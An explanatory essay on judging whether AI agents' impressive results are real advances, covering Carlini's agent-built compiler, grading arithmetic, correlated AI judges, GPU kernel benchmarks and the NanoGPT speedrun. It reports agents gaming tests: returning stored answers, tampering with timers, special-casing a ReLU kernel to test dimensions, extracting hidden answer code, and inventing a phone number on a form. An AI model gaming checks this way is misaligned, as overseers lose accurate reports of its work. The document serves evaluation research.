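# How to judge whether an AI agent's impressive result is a real advance

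## Why an impressive result is hard to grade

An AI agent is a language model that works through a long task on its own inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop to work in. A few years ago such systems returned a function or a paragraph, which a reader could check at a glance. In 2026 they return finished work, such as a fast routine for a graphics chip, an algorithm, a mathematical proof or a research paper with experiments. Even people who know the field often find it hard to tell whether such work is a real advance or an ordinary attempt that looks good.

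In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes using 16 copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler from scratch. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. His scaffold was crude. A loop started a new session whenever an agent finished, and the agents claimed jobs by writing small text files so that no two would work on the same one. After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the agents had produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build a working Linux system for three families of processor, passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites, and could compile and run the video game Doom.

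A competent programmer given this compiler would be impressed but could not assess it in a day. Reading the code at one line a second would take about 28 hours. She could rerun the tests, but Carlini had gathered them to steer the agents, so a pass mostly confirms that the agents met the targets they were given. Carlini himself warns that with autonomous systems it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. He also lists the compiler's defects, including two that a reader would not discover by watching Linux start. For one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, the compiler hands the work to GCC, the long-established free compiler it was supposed to do without. Even with all its optimisations on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations off.

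### Four questions

The word "impressive" combines four questions about a result: whether it is correct, whether it is new, whether it matters, and whether the system would do it again. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), the engineer who built the Clang compiler, reviewed the project's source code and its commit history (the dated record of every change). His answers differ from question to question.

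On correctness he was wary. Several design choices looked to him like ways of passing the tests, where a human engineer would have built something general, and he expected the compiler to do badly on programs outside its test suite. Its public list of bugs seemed to bear him out. On newness he was blunt: "I see nothing novel in this implementation." The agents had no internet access, which is why Carlini calls the project a clean-room implementation. But Lattner thinks the model had plainly absorbed GCC and LLVM, another widely used compiler system, during training. Those systems are prior art, meaning earlier published work that already contains the result or most of it. (He does not hold this against the model, having learned from GCC himself.)

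Whether the compiler matters depends on what one wanted from it. Lattner compares it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team, which no compiler engineer needs. He also calls it a milestone for the industry, because the agents kept a large system coherent. Both judgements can be right, so a grader who reports only "significant" or "not significant" leaves it unclear which one she made.

Neither man could answer the last question, which is how often Opus 4.6 would succeed at the project. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models, and Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any real large project. That is good evidence of progress between models but little evidence of Opus 4.6's success rate. Measuring that rate with twenty repeats would cost around $400,000.

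Many results are one-shot, meaning they are the finished output of a single autonomous run, with no earlier attempts to compare them with. For example, in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had one agent build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review into the App Store. They point out that a single success can show that a task is feasible but is little evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

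In tests that are inexpensive to repeat, there is a large gap between solving a task once and solving it every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 attempts by each model at each of 507 business tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 86.79% of the tasks at least once and 22.00% of them all 20 times. The models' ranking also changed with the measure, with GPT-6 Astra fifth on average success and second on solving a task every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the term "outcome consistency" for the tendency to succeed or fail in the same way on repeated attempts at the same task. A system that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the measure means little without the success rate. The percentages for office workflows will not carry over to compilers, but they are a good reason to be cautious about inferring reliability from one success.

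### What a program can score

A verifiable task has a result that a program can score or check without human judgement, for instance by testing whether compiled code prints the right output. An open-ended task has no reference answer and no single agreed score, so someone must judge the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set such a task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, giving agents the research question behind an unpublished paper and asking them to write a paper.

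*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) notes that a computer can run a candidate program, rerun a calculation, or check a formal theorem (often in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step). Judging novelty, explanatory importance and whether an author has missed earlier literature takes an expert. Of the four questions, then, a machine can often settle whether a result is correct and, if runs are cheap, can help determine whether the system would do it again. People still have to judge whether the result is new and important.

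The grading method can move a task from one side to the other. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of GDPval, a set of long tasks that OpenAI designed for expert graders. People now commonly quote results from a version graded by a language model. A rubric, which is a written list of conditions each marked as met or not met, falls somewhere in between. For Carlini's project, a useful condition would have been "Builds Linux without calling another compiler", which the compiler would have failed on PC processors.

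Any claim of improvement also needs a baseline, which is the existing solution that the new one is compared with. A headline could honestly report either that Claude's compiler is less efficient than GCC with its optimisations off, or that it is a big improvement on the Opus 4.5 attempt.

An agent given a fixed score and a baseline can go hill-climbing, which means trying many small changes and keeping those that raise the score. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, describes a clear example in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent adjust the training code of a small language model for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. The same 20 changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11%, which is a useful check because tricks that suited only the small model would probably not have helped the larger one. The critics Kahn reports disputed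 the novelty of the work, not the 11%. They said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods for automatic tuning. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent could write arbitrary code and learn from its previous experiments.

But hill-climbing requires a score to raise. Kirgis and colleagues argue that no agent can use it to choose which hypotheses to test, or to recognize that an approach has failed and it should start over. Those parts of research have no score until someone has already made the judgement.

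### What the finished product hides

Output-based judgement means grading only the finished product, such as the kernel, proof or paper. Process-based judgement means grading how the product was made, using code, logs and the record of the agent's steps. Apple accepted the iPhone app, for example, and anyone grading only the output would have passed it. But Kapoor and colleagues learned from the logs that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's review form.

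Reading an agent's logs is slow. Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours on the logs of the agents' research runs, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so even a careful reader will miss things.

The process behind a result matters most when the agent has engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, caught the model extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when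 METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (with a very large margin of error) when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. A reader who saw only one of these numbers couldn't tell how much it depended on the way cheating was counted.

Logs of the published run can't correct for a selection effect, the distortion that arises when someone shows only the best of many attempts. Kirgis and colleagues describe how a developer could create this effect by sending many AI-written papers to conferences, announcing the acceptances and never mentioning the rejections. The acceptances would be real, but without a count of the rejections, readers would learn almost nothing about how often the system produces good research.

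### Why a passed result is usually ordinary

When real advances are rare, even a good grader can pass mostly ordinary work. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 agent output in 100 is a real advance, and that a grader passes 90% of real advances and mistakenly passes 10% of ordinary attempts. Out of 1,000 outputs, 10 are real advances and 990 are ordinary. The grader passes 9 of the 10 and 99 of the 990. Only 9 of the 108 passed outputs, about 8%, are real advances.

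The 108 then go to another grader who is just as good and whose mistakes are independent of hers. On average, he passes 8.1 of the 9 real advances (90%) and 9.9 of the 99 ordinary attempts (10%), which raises the share of real advances to 45%.

| Stage | Real advances left | Ordinary attempts left | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After one check | 9 | 99 | 8% |
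| After a second, independent check | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| After a second check that half of the first grader's mistakes also fool | 8.1 | 49.5 | 14% |

Each independent check multiplies the odds that an output is real by the ratio of the two pass rates, here 90% to 10%, or 9. The odds start at 1 to 99, rise to 9 to 99 after one check, and reach 81 to 99 after two. Rejecting more ordinary work therefore helps a grader far more than passing more real advances. If the first grader caught all 10 real advances instead of 9, the share of passed outputs that are real would rise from 8% to 9% after one check. If she instead cut her mistaken passes from 10% to 1%, that share would rise to 48%. The starting rate matters just as much. If 1 output in 10 were real, a single check by the original grader would bring the share to 50%.

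The bottom row of the table is more realistic than the one above it. Two checks are independent only if an ordinary attempt that fooled the first grader is no more likely than any other ordinary attempt to fool the second. But two reviewers usually read the same write-up, run the same tests and learned from the same textbooks, so a polished piece of work that fools one often fools the other for the same reason. Anyone who reran Carlini's test suites would get 99% again but learn nothing new about the programs outside them.

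Developers now use panels of AI models to grade other models' work, but the judges can make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The number of independent judges a panel is worth was calculated as n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.391, the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 questions, compared with an expected total of less than one if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges.

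*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a different panel of ten judges was equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. The judges were AI models working on questions with known answers, so the figures can't be applied exactly to mathematicians reading a proof, though the mechanism seems likely to be the same.

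### Correct, new and unimportant

This arithmetic assumes that people agree on which outputs are real advances, but RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that. The commentary argues that a correct new finding is easy to produce, since anyone can combine a few well-known facts into a true statement that nobody has written down. It is hard to produce one that is also interesting and important, and what researchers find important depends partly on taste and fashion, more than they like to admit. The commentary therefore predicts that some experts will call an AI result groundbreaking while others call it obvious, and that nonexperts won't be able to tell who is right.

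One partial solution is to look at tasks that specialists considered difficult before any AI attempted them, usually ones with a record of human progress. The exponential time hypothesis is a recent example. It holds that some problems are so hard that a computer can solve them only by trying nearly every possible answer, and hundreds of studies rely on it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each announced that one of their models disproved it. A correct disproof would clearly matter, but whether either one is correct is still an open question. In *Shock, vindication, regret*, an AFP interview published by The Standard, three leading specialists who are helping to organise an independent review respond to the news. One of them, Ramamohan Paturi, who co-proposed the hypothesis, says that "a company's announcement cannot substitute for the community's assessment."

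However, an advance on a hard problem can still be small. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, with a long list of human records. In an April note, METR (2026) examined four records that credit an AI agent alongside a person, and judged that all four were real improvements but none was deep.

The nine cases below run roughly from results that a program can score to results that only a specialist can assess. The first two are GPU kernels, whose speedups shrank under better tests, and the speedrun. Next come a matrix algorithm whose importance specialists dispute, the Erdős problems, where someone had to count the failed and rediscovered solutions, and proofs that a machine checked before people understood them. People grade the results in the last four cases. Mathematicians do so in First Proof, and in the case after it researchers rated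 ideas before and after anyone had tried them. The last two cases are research papers written by agents. In one, people who had worked on the same question assessed the work, and in the other, graders compared each paper with its own code and logs.

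## GPU kernel speedups that shrink under better tests

A GPU kernel is a small program that does one calculation on a graphics chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Most AI developers never write kernels themselves, because they use PyTorch, a popular library that calls kernels specialists have already tuned. Many of those kernels are written in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Few people can write a fast kernel, and AI companies spend so much on computing that even a small speedup is worth having. The work also looks easy to grade, because a program can check a kernel's answers and measure how long it takes to run.

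KernelBench, a benchmark that Stanford researchers released in 2025, does this for 250 problems. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short chains of operations, and Level 3 has 50 whole neural networks. Each problem is a piece of PyTorch code, and the model has to write a kernel that computes the same thing faster. The test program gives both versions the same random inputs and accepts the kernel if its outputs match PyTorch's within a small tolerance, which is needed because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. The speedup is PyTorch's time divided by the kernel's time, so if PyTorch takes 10 milliseconds, a kernel that takes 5 scores 2x and one that takes 20 scores 0.5x.

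Researchers usually average speedups with the geometric mean, which multiplies n speedups together and takes the nth root. Results of 2x and 0.5x then correctly average to 1x, whereas their ordinary average is 1.25x. The geometric mean also reduces the effect of a single absurd value. If 99 kernels match the baseline and one scores 374x, the ordinary average is 4.73x and the geometric mean is 1.06x. Another common measure is the share of problems on which the kernel is both correct and faster than the baseline, regardless of how much faster.

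### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote kernels automatically. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, describe how it worked. Language models first translated each PyTorch problem into a working kernel. An evolutionary search then improved it. The system showed the models up to five earlier kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, together with data on where the time went, and asked for better ones. (AlphaEvolve, the source of the matrix algorithm discussed later, uses a similar kind of search.)

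In its announcement, Sakana claimed speedups as high as 10 to 100 times over PyTorch (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 401*). In the paper, the median speedup was only 1.34x on all 250 KernelBench problems and 1.52x on the 186 where the system at least matched PyTorch. Sakana also released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified.

Sakana credited one kernel with a speedup of about 150x, but when outside users ran it, it was about three times slower than PyTorch. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reproduces the company's explanation that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana apologised, repaired the test program and promised to revise the paper. It had already thrown out some early results because kernels were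 reusing the output of a previous PyTorch run, so it knew about this type of problem but missed other instances.

*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to its own benchmark, explains how a common version of the exploit works. The test program runs PyTorch first, which leaves the correct answer in the GPU's memory. A kernel that does nothing can then receive the same block of memory for its output. The test program finds the correct answer there and passes the kernel, which has taken almost no time.

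According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarises a Nikkei Asia report, Ha said that preliminary results put the true gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or 1.1x to 2x. The original median of 1.52x is inside that range but doesn't confirm it, because it came from the same faulty tests. Still, a few false extreme values barely change a median, whereas a headline about the best kernels depends entirely on the extreme values.

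Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), introduced a stricter benchmark and gave examples of kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50x to 120x. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) still used Sakana's archive of old kernels as a comparison for 59 problems, but had to screen it first. For each problem, a review loop checked the kernels marked correct from fastest to slowest, rejecting any that gamed the test or only called PyTorch, until it found an acceptable one.

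### A stronger baseline and hidden inputs

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that a weak baseline can inflate speedups far more than the kind of cheating seen in the Sakana episode. In May 2026 they tested seven models on KernelBench, using Nvidia's H200 chip. Each model wrote five kernels per problem, without feedback, and the fastest correct one counted. This rule makes good correctness tests especially important, because a kernel that passes the test without doing the work will usually be the fastest of the five.

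The researchers removed three Level 2 problems whose PyTorch code always produces zero. GPT-5.5 had detected this and returned zeros, for speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. Zero is the right answer for every input, so this isn't cheating, but the speedups don't measure how well the model writes kernels. Putting the three problems back would raise its final Level 2 average from 0.85x to about 0.98x, even though there are 97 others.

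They then strengthened the baseline. By default, PyTorch multiplies 32-bit numbers at full precision. Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2020 offer TF32, a format that keeps 19 of the 32 bits and runs on Tensor Cores, special units for multiplying matrices. TF32 can make large multiplications up to eight times faster with a negligible loss of accuracy for running neural networks, and one line of PyTorch code turns it on. A kernel that uses TF32 looks very fast next to a baseline that doesn't, but any PyTorch user could get the same gain by adding that line.

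Zhang and colleagues also changed the correctness tests. KernelBench's original inputs for these problems were random numbers between 0 and 1. The researchers tested each kernel on those numbers, then on the same numbers multiplied by 3, multiplied by 0.01, and with their signs reversed. Larger numbers expose overflow, tiny ones expose rounding errors near zero, and negative ones expose kernels that work only for positive inputs. A kernel that failed any of the four tests was credited with no speedup for that problem. The researchers kept the input dimensions fixed because human specialists also write kernels for particular dimensions.

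With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43x to 0.88x, so its kernels took about 14% longer than PyTorch. No model averaged more than 1x at any of the three levels.

| Model | Average speedup | Correct | Faster than PyTorch | Used less memory than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88x | 98.4% | 53.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80x | 90.7% | 51.4% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61x | 89.9% | 39.7% | 54.3% |
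| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60x | 87.9% | 42.1% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57x | 94.3% | 40.5% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48x | 96.8% | 42.9% | 63.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47x | 93.5% | 40.9% | 61.9% |

Writing correct kernels is evidently much easier than writing fast ones. Gemini 3 Flash got nearly everything right, but its kernels were on average half as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues describe a modest slowdown as typical, and it was for most of the seven models. GPT-5.5, however, beat PyTorch on 53% of problems, so its typical kernel was a little faster, but larger slowdowns on the other problems pulled its average speedup below 1x.

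### How much of the drop was cheating

Zhang and colleagues also measured the effect of each change separately. At Level 2, GPT-5.5's speedup fell from 1.67x to 0.88x with the TF32 baseline, then to 0.85x when the hidden inputs were added. Almost all of the drop occurred because the original baseline ran PyTorch with a standard feature switched off. Someone who saw only the first and last numbers could easily conclude that half of the gain had been fraudulent.

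At Level 1, by contrast, the hidden inputs alone lowered GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.37x to 1.17x, and the TF32 baseline lowered it further to 0.90x. Many Level 1 problems involve no matrix multiplication, so TF32 doesn't speed them up, and their simplicity makes shortcuts easier to find. At least one model's kernel failed on the hidden inputs in 35 of the 250 problems, and 26 of those were at Level 1.

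A failure on hidden inputs isn't necessarily evidence of cheating either. One GPT-5.5 kernel computed the variance of a set of numbers as the average of their squares minus the square of their average. This formula is algebraically correct and needs fewer passes through memory, but subtracting two large, nearly equal quantities destroys most of the accurate digits. The kernel passed on numbers between 0 and 1 but was wrong by 0.236 when the inputs were three times larger. Human programmers also make this well-known numerical mistake.

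One weakness of the 0.88x figure is that it depends on the tolerance for rounding error. When Zhang and colleagues made the tolerance ten times stricter, GPT-5.5's Level 1 speedup rose from 0.90x to 1.25x, while its share of correct kernels fell from 99% to 83%. The speedup rose because the stricter test excluded problems on which the kernels were slow, not because the kernels had improved. The researchers give good reasons for the looser tolerance, but the claim that no model beats PyTorch at any level depends on it.

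The TF32 baseline may also be somewhat unfair to the models. They were given KernelBench's standard prompt, which predates this comparison, and a model may have kept full 32-bit precision in an attempt to follow it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their correction penalises models for using Nvidia's own library for matrix multiplication, which is often sensible. However, they did not use PyTorch's automatic optimiser as the baseline, which they expect would have widened the gap at Levels 2 and 3.

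The paper's best evidence that the models have real skill comes from repeating the experiment in BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores automatically. The prompt told the models to optimise for BF16. On the hidden inputs, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63x at Level 2 and 1.12x at Level 3, but still only 0.90x at Level 1. BF16 is common in large language models, so a practitioner might care more about these numbers than the 0.88x.

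A faster kernel can also use more memory, which KernelBench did not measure. A model that barely fits on a chip will crash if the faster kernel needs more room. GPT-5.5's kernels used less memory than PyTorch on 82% of single operations but only 36% of whole networks, and 28% of its correct kernels used more.

### The 374x ReLU kernel

The largest speedup in the test, 374x, was for ReLU, an operation that replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. KernelBench's test inputs for it were all positive, so the correct output was identical to the input. The prompt included the code that generated those inputs. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had exactly 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, as the test input did, and if so returned it unchanged.

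The program ran a proper ReLU kernel for inputs of any other size, so a tester who tried different sizes would have seen only correct answers, even with negative numbers. Zhang and colleagues caught the shortcut by keeping the size fixed and reversing the signs. They call it deliberate reward hacking, and the exact dimensions in the code make an innocent explanation hard to believe.

But someone with no knowledge of CUDA could have rejected the score with arithmetic. Suppose a kernel applies ReLU to one billion 32-bit numbers. Each number takes 4 bytes, so the kernel must read 4 GB and write 4 GB. The H200 can move at most 4.8 TB per second between its main memory and its processors, so moving 8 GB takes at least 1.7 milliseconds. If PyTorch takes 2 milliseconds, no kernel that performs the whole computation can achieve a speedup of more than about 1.2x over it.

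The real test input had 1.6 billion numbers, so processing it would take at least about 2.7 milliseconds. For the 374x speedup to be real, PyTorch would have had to take at least a second on an operation that amounts to one pass through memory.

Operations with more arithmetic are also limited by the chip's peak calculating speed. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of an Nvidia H100 chip multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers. The job needs about 137 billion operations, which take 0.138 milliseconds at a peak rate of 990 trillion per second. Moving the data takes only about 0.03 milliseconds. The kernel needs at least the longer of the two times, so any result below 0.138 milliseconds is suspect. The lab advises suspicion even of a kernel that exactly reaches the limit, because real kernels have overheads that the calculation ignores.

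Very short problems are also misleading, because the fixed time needed to start a kernel can hide the difference between a good kernel and a bad one. In the original KernelBench, ReLU took 0.013 milliseconds on an H100. The lab enlarged the problem until it took about 7 milliseconds.

Comparing a speedup with the hardware limit can expose absurd claims, but it won't reveal that a kernel gained 15% by skipping a step if the hardware would have allowed 50%. The limit also applies only if the work is necessary, which it isn't when a problem's output is always zero. GPT-5.5 got a 235x speedup on one such problem, and its answer was correct.

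### From a hardware limit to a score

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, built a benchmark at Nvidia around this idea. Its 235 problems come from 124 AI models, and for each one a program calculates the minimum time that the hardware allows. "SOL" stands for speed of light, engineers' slang for that limit. The score is

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / [(T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL)]

where T_b is the baseline's time, T_k is the kernel's time and T_SOL is the minimum time. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. In the ReLU example, with a baseline of 2 milliseconds and a limit of 1.7, a kernel that took 1.8 milliseconds would score 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75. Its speedup would be only 1.11x, but it would have closed two thirds of the gap that anyone could close.

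Lin and colleagues found kernels that were 10 times faster than PyTorch but still more than 10 times slower than the hardware limit. Across their agents' kernels, speedup over PyTorch was almost unrelated to how far the kernel remained from the limit, with a correlation of 0.10. In the benchmark, a kernel that beats the limit is a reason to audit both the kernel and the calculation of the limit.

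The new score still depends on a baseline, and Nvidia has not released the baselines it uses. So outsiders can check how close a kernel is to the limit but can't fully reproduce its score.

To create those baselines, Nvidia had its own agents optimise every problem. Its checks rejected 589 of their submissions, or 14.5%, for reward hacking. The most common methods were as follows.

| Exploit | Submissions | How it works | Defence |
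|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | Calculates with 16-bit numbers and converts the answer back to 32 bits | Tighter limits on rounding error |
| Tampering with the timer | 134 | Replaces the functions that measure the time | Checks before and after the run that those functions are the originals |
| Hidden work | 100 | Puts the calculation in a queue that the timer doesn't watch | A ban on extra queues |
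| Stored answers | 67 | Calculates once during the correctness check and returns the saved answer during timing | Fresh copies of the inputs at new memory addresses for every run |

The most common exploit is to speed up a kernel by computing with fewer bits without disclosing it. A similar difference in precision made KernelBench's old baseline look slow. Whether using fewer bits counts as cheating depends on what the task allowed. Lin and colleagues permit it when the answer is still accurate enough, and Zhang and colleagues let PyTorch use fewer bits too.

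Some exploits were much subtler than the ReLU shortcut. In one, the agent recorded a sequence of GPU operations for the test program to replay. The calculation ran during the recording and produced the right answer, but a mismatch between two software libraries kept it out of the recording itself, so the timed replays finished very quickly without doing the calculation. Nvidia also has a language model read all submissions, and people review any kernel that might become a new baseline, because agents keep finding tricks that the automatic checks don't cover.

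### Agents with a profiler

Zhang and colleagues gave the models a single attempt at each kernel, but engineers write fast kernels by repeatedly revising the code with the help of a profiler, a tool that shows where a kernel spends its time. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, August 2026) describes a team of agents that work this way, all running Claude Opus 4.6. One agent plans, several write and test code in parallel, one merges the best changes, one runs the profiler and one searches the web. The agents could edit only the kernel, not the tests. They used about 1.9 billion tokens on three kernels for operations in DeepSeek's language models.

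The reported speedups over the PyTorch reference code were 93x, 181x and 1,101x. That code was a very weak baseline, since the kernels in FlashInfer, an established library, already beat it by 47x, 10x and 52x. Dividing the reported speedups by FlashInfer's gives speedups over FlashInfer of about 2.0x, 18x and 21x. The team took all the measurements on its own machine.

Luo and colleagues entered the kernel with the 2.0x speedup in a kernel-writing contest at the 2026 MLSys conference. The kernel runs a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token to a few of many small networks. The contest organisers measured a 1.71x speedup over FlashInfer, a little below the team's figure. The best score in the track for agents working with human help was 1.68x, too close to 1.71x to say much about which was better. The organisers sent the result by email, and prize-eligibility rules kept the team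 off the list of winners, so the public evidence is the team's own account. The evidence for the 18x and 21x speedups is the team's local measurements.

Earlier in the project, the mixture-of-experts kernel had sometimes shown speedups of more than 1,000x. The test program reused the same inputs on every repetition, and an agent had stored the first answer and returned it on later repetitions. The team then told every agent that such tricks were forbidden.

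But the final 1,101x speedup, for another kernel, has a legitimate explanation. That kernel picks out the 2,048 most relevant tokens in a text. If the text has 2,048 tokens or fewer, all of them qualify and none need scoring, but the PyTorch code scores them anyway. The text was that short in 69 of the 128 test cases. On longer texts, the speedup was between 107x and 756x. A speedup above 1,000x was therefore false for one kernel and apparently real for another, and telling them apart required knowing what work each kernel had skipped and whether it was safe to skip.

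People contributed mainly by redirecting the agents when they got stuck, for example when the agents kept making small adjustments long after progress had stopped. Luo and colleagues stress that nobody on the team reviewed or edited the kernel code. This makes the result more impressive as automation, but confidence in the kernels therefore depends on tests, and the agents had already defeated one version of them.

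Repeated feedback may make such exploits more likely. Zhang and colleagues warn that if an agent learns which hidden test it failed, it can adjust its kernel to pass that test without fixing the fault. One remedy is to give the agent no access to the real evaluation, as *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does in a study of thousands of agent runs, some on GPU kernels.

### What reading the code can settle

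After both corrections, 453 kernels in Zhang and colleagues' test were still faster than PyTorch. The researchers had the language models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read all of them. Both models flagged the same six as cheating, and people then checked these. Two turned out to be normal practice. They used a fixed loop length that matched the problem size, which helps the compiler produce faster code.

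One of the other four, by Kimi K2.6, scored 8.3x on a problem that averages a quantity over a table of about a billion random entries. The kernel multiplied each row by a number that it should have applied to a column, an error a specialist could find by reading a single line. With so many random entries, the average was almost the same either way, so the kernel passed on all four sets of inputs.

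Another kernel is harder to classify. GPT-5.5 had to compute running products along rows of 32,768 numbers, and its kernel filled each row with zeros in advance, then stopped as soon as the product reached zero. Both judges called this a hack and the researchers agreed, but a specialist might reasonably call the kernel correct. It gives the right answer for any finite inputs, because zero times any finite number is zero. Its 4.3x speedup is misleading, though, because it depends on the test data. The test uses random numbers between 0 and 1, and within about 150 steps their product becomes too small for the computer to represent, so the kernel skips nearly all of the work. It would skip nothing on data whose running product never reaches zero.

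Reading the code is a much poorer guide to speed. Gemini 3 Flash rearranged a network's tables of weights in advance so that the chip wouldn't have to do it during the calculation. This is textbook advice, but Nvidia's library already handles the rearrangement with almost no overhead. The kernel ran at 0.26 times the baseline speed and used 1.81 times as much memory.

Even experts can struggle to explain their measurements. For one Level 2 problem, GPT-5.5 combined the four steps after a matrix multiplication into one (fusion). Its kernel ran at 1.70x PyTorch's speed in BF16 but 0.21x in 32-bit arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the multiplication taking up more of the total time in the 32-bit case. But by their rough timings, PyTorch took about 0.95 milliseconds in total, including 0.15 for the four steps. At 0.21x, the kernel took about 4.5 milliseconds, so something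 other than the fused steps must have slowed it down. Perhaps its matrix multiplication ran without TF32; profiling the kernel would show whether it did.

Lin and colleagues found submissions whose kernels reviewers could not read because they were precompiled machine code disguised as a long string of text.

If the code is open, a specialist can judge whether the idea is new, which speed tests don't measure. GPT-5.5's kernel for GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, ran 8.5 times faster than PyTorch, used half the memory and passed every test. PyTorch runs that version of GELU as seven separate kernels, each reading from and writing to memory, and GPT-5.5 combined them into one. The gain is real, but Zhang and colleagues call the method a mechanical pattern that language models can reliably produce. They contrast it with FlashAttention, a kernel published by human researchers in 2022 that made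 a central operation of language models two to four times faster and whose memory use grows with the length of the text instead of its square. Zhang and colleagues don't think current models have shown this level of hardware-specific reasoning at scale. Luo and colleagues' kernels might be a counterexample, but a specialist would have to read them to find out.

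## The NanoGPT speedrun, a climb on a task agreed to be hard

Many kernel speedups looked large because they were measured against a weak baseline. The NanoGPT speedrun has a much stronger one, which people have been improving in public since May 2024. Contestants race to train a language model with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on web text to a validation loss of 3.28, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts text outside its training data. At a loss of 3.28, the model is about as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely ones.

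The contest began with a time of 45 minutes. By March 2026, according to METR's April note, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Each record comes with its code and a description of the change. Progress is now slow. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students ran dozens of failed experiments before finding a change that cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds.

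Because dozens of people have already worked on the speedrun, a grader doesn't have to decide whether the task is hard. She can also judge an agent's gain by how much effort people needed for a similar one.

### What people pay for 1%

In July, METR (2026) estimated the cost of that effort by interviewing two people who had set 25 of the records. For six of those records, they remembered spending between 5 and 40 hours on each, or 142 hours in total, for a combined gain of 9.8%. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR's final estimate was 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

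That price held roughly steady while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. But it was only about $200 before roughly the 19th record, while contributors were mostly adopting techniques others had already developed. So a 1% gain means little unless you know where in the series of records it came.

METR's $2,500 figure is probably too low because it leaves out time spent thinking and talking about ideas. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours on this over the year, or about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, which is enough to roughly double the cost.

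METR then had six models work on the code from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each run could last five days and cost up to $10,000, including the chips. Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At METR's rate, people would make it about 4% faster for $10,000.

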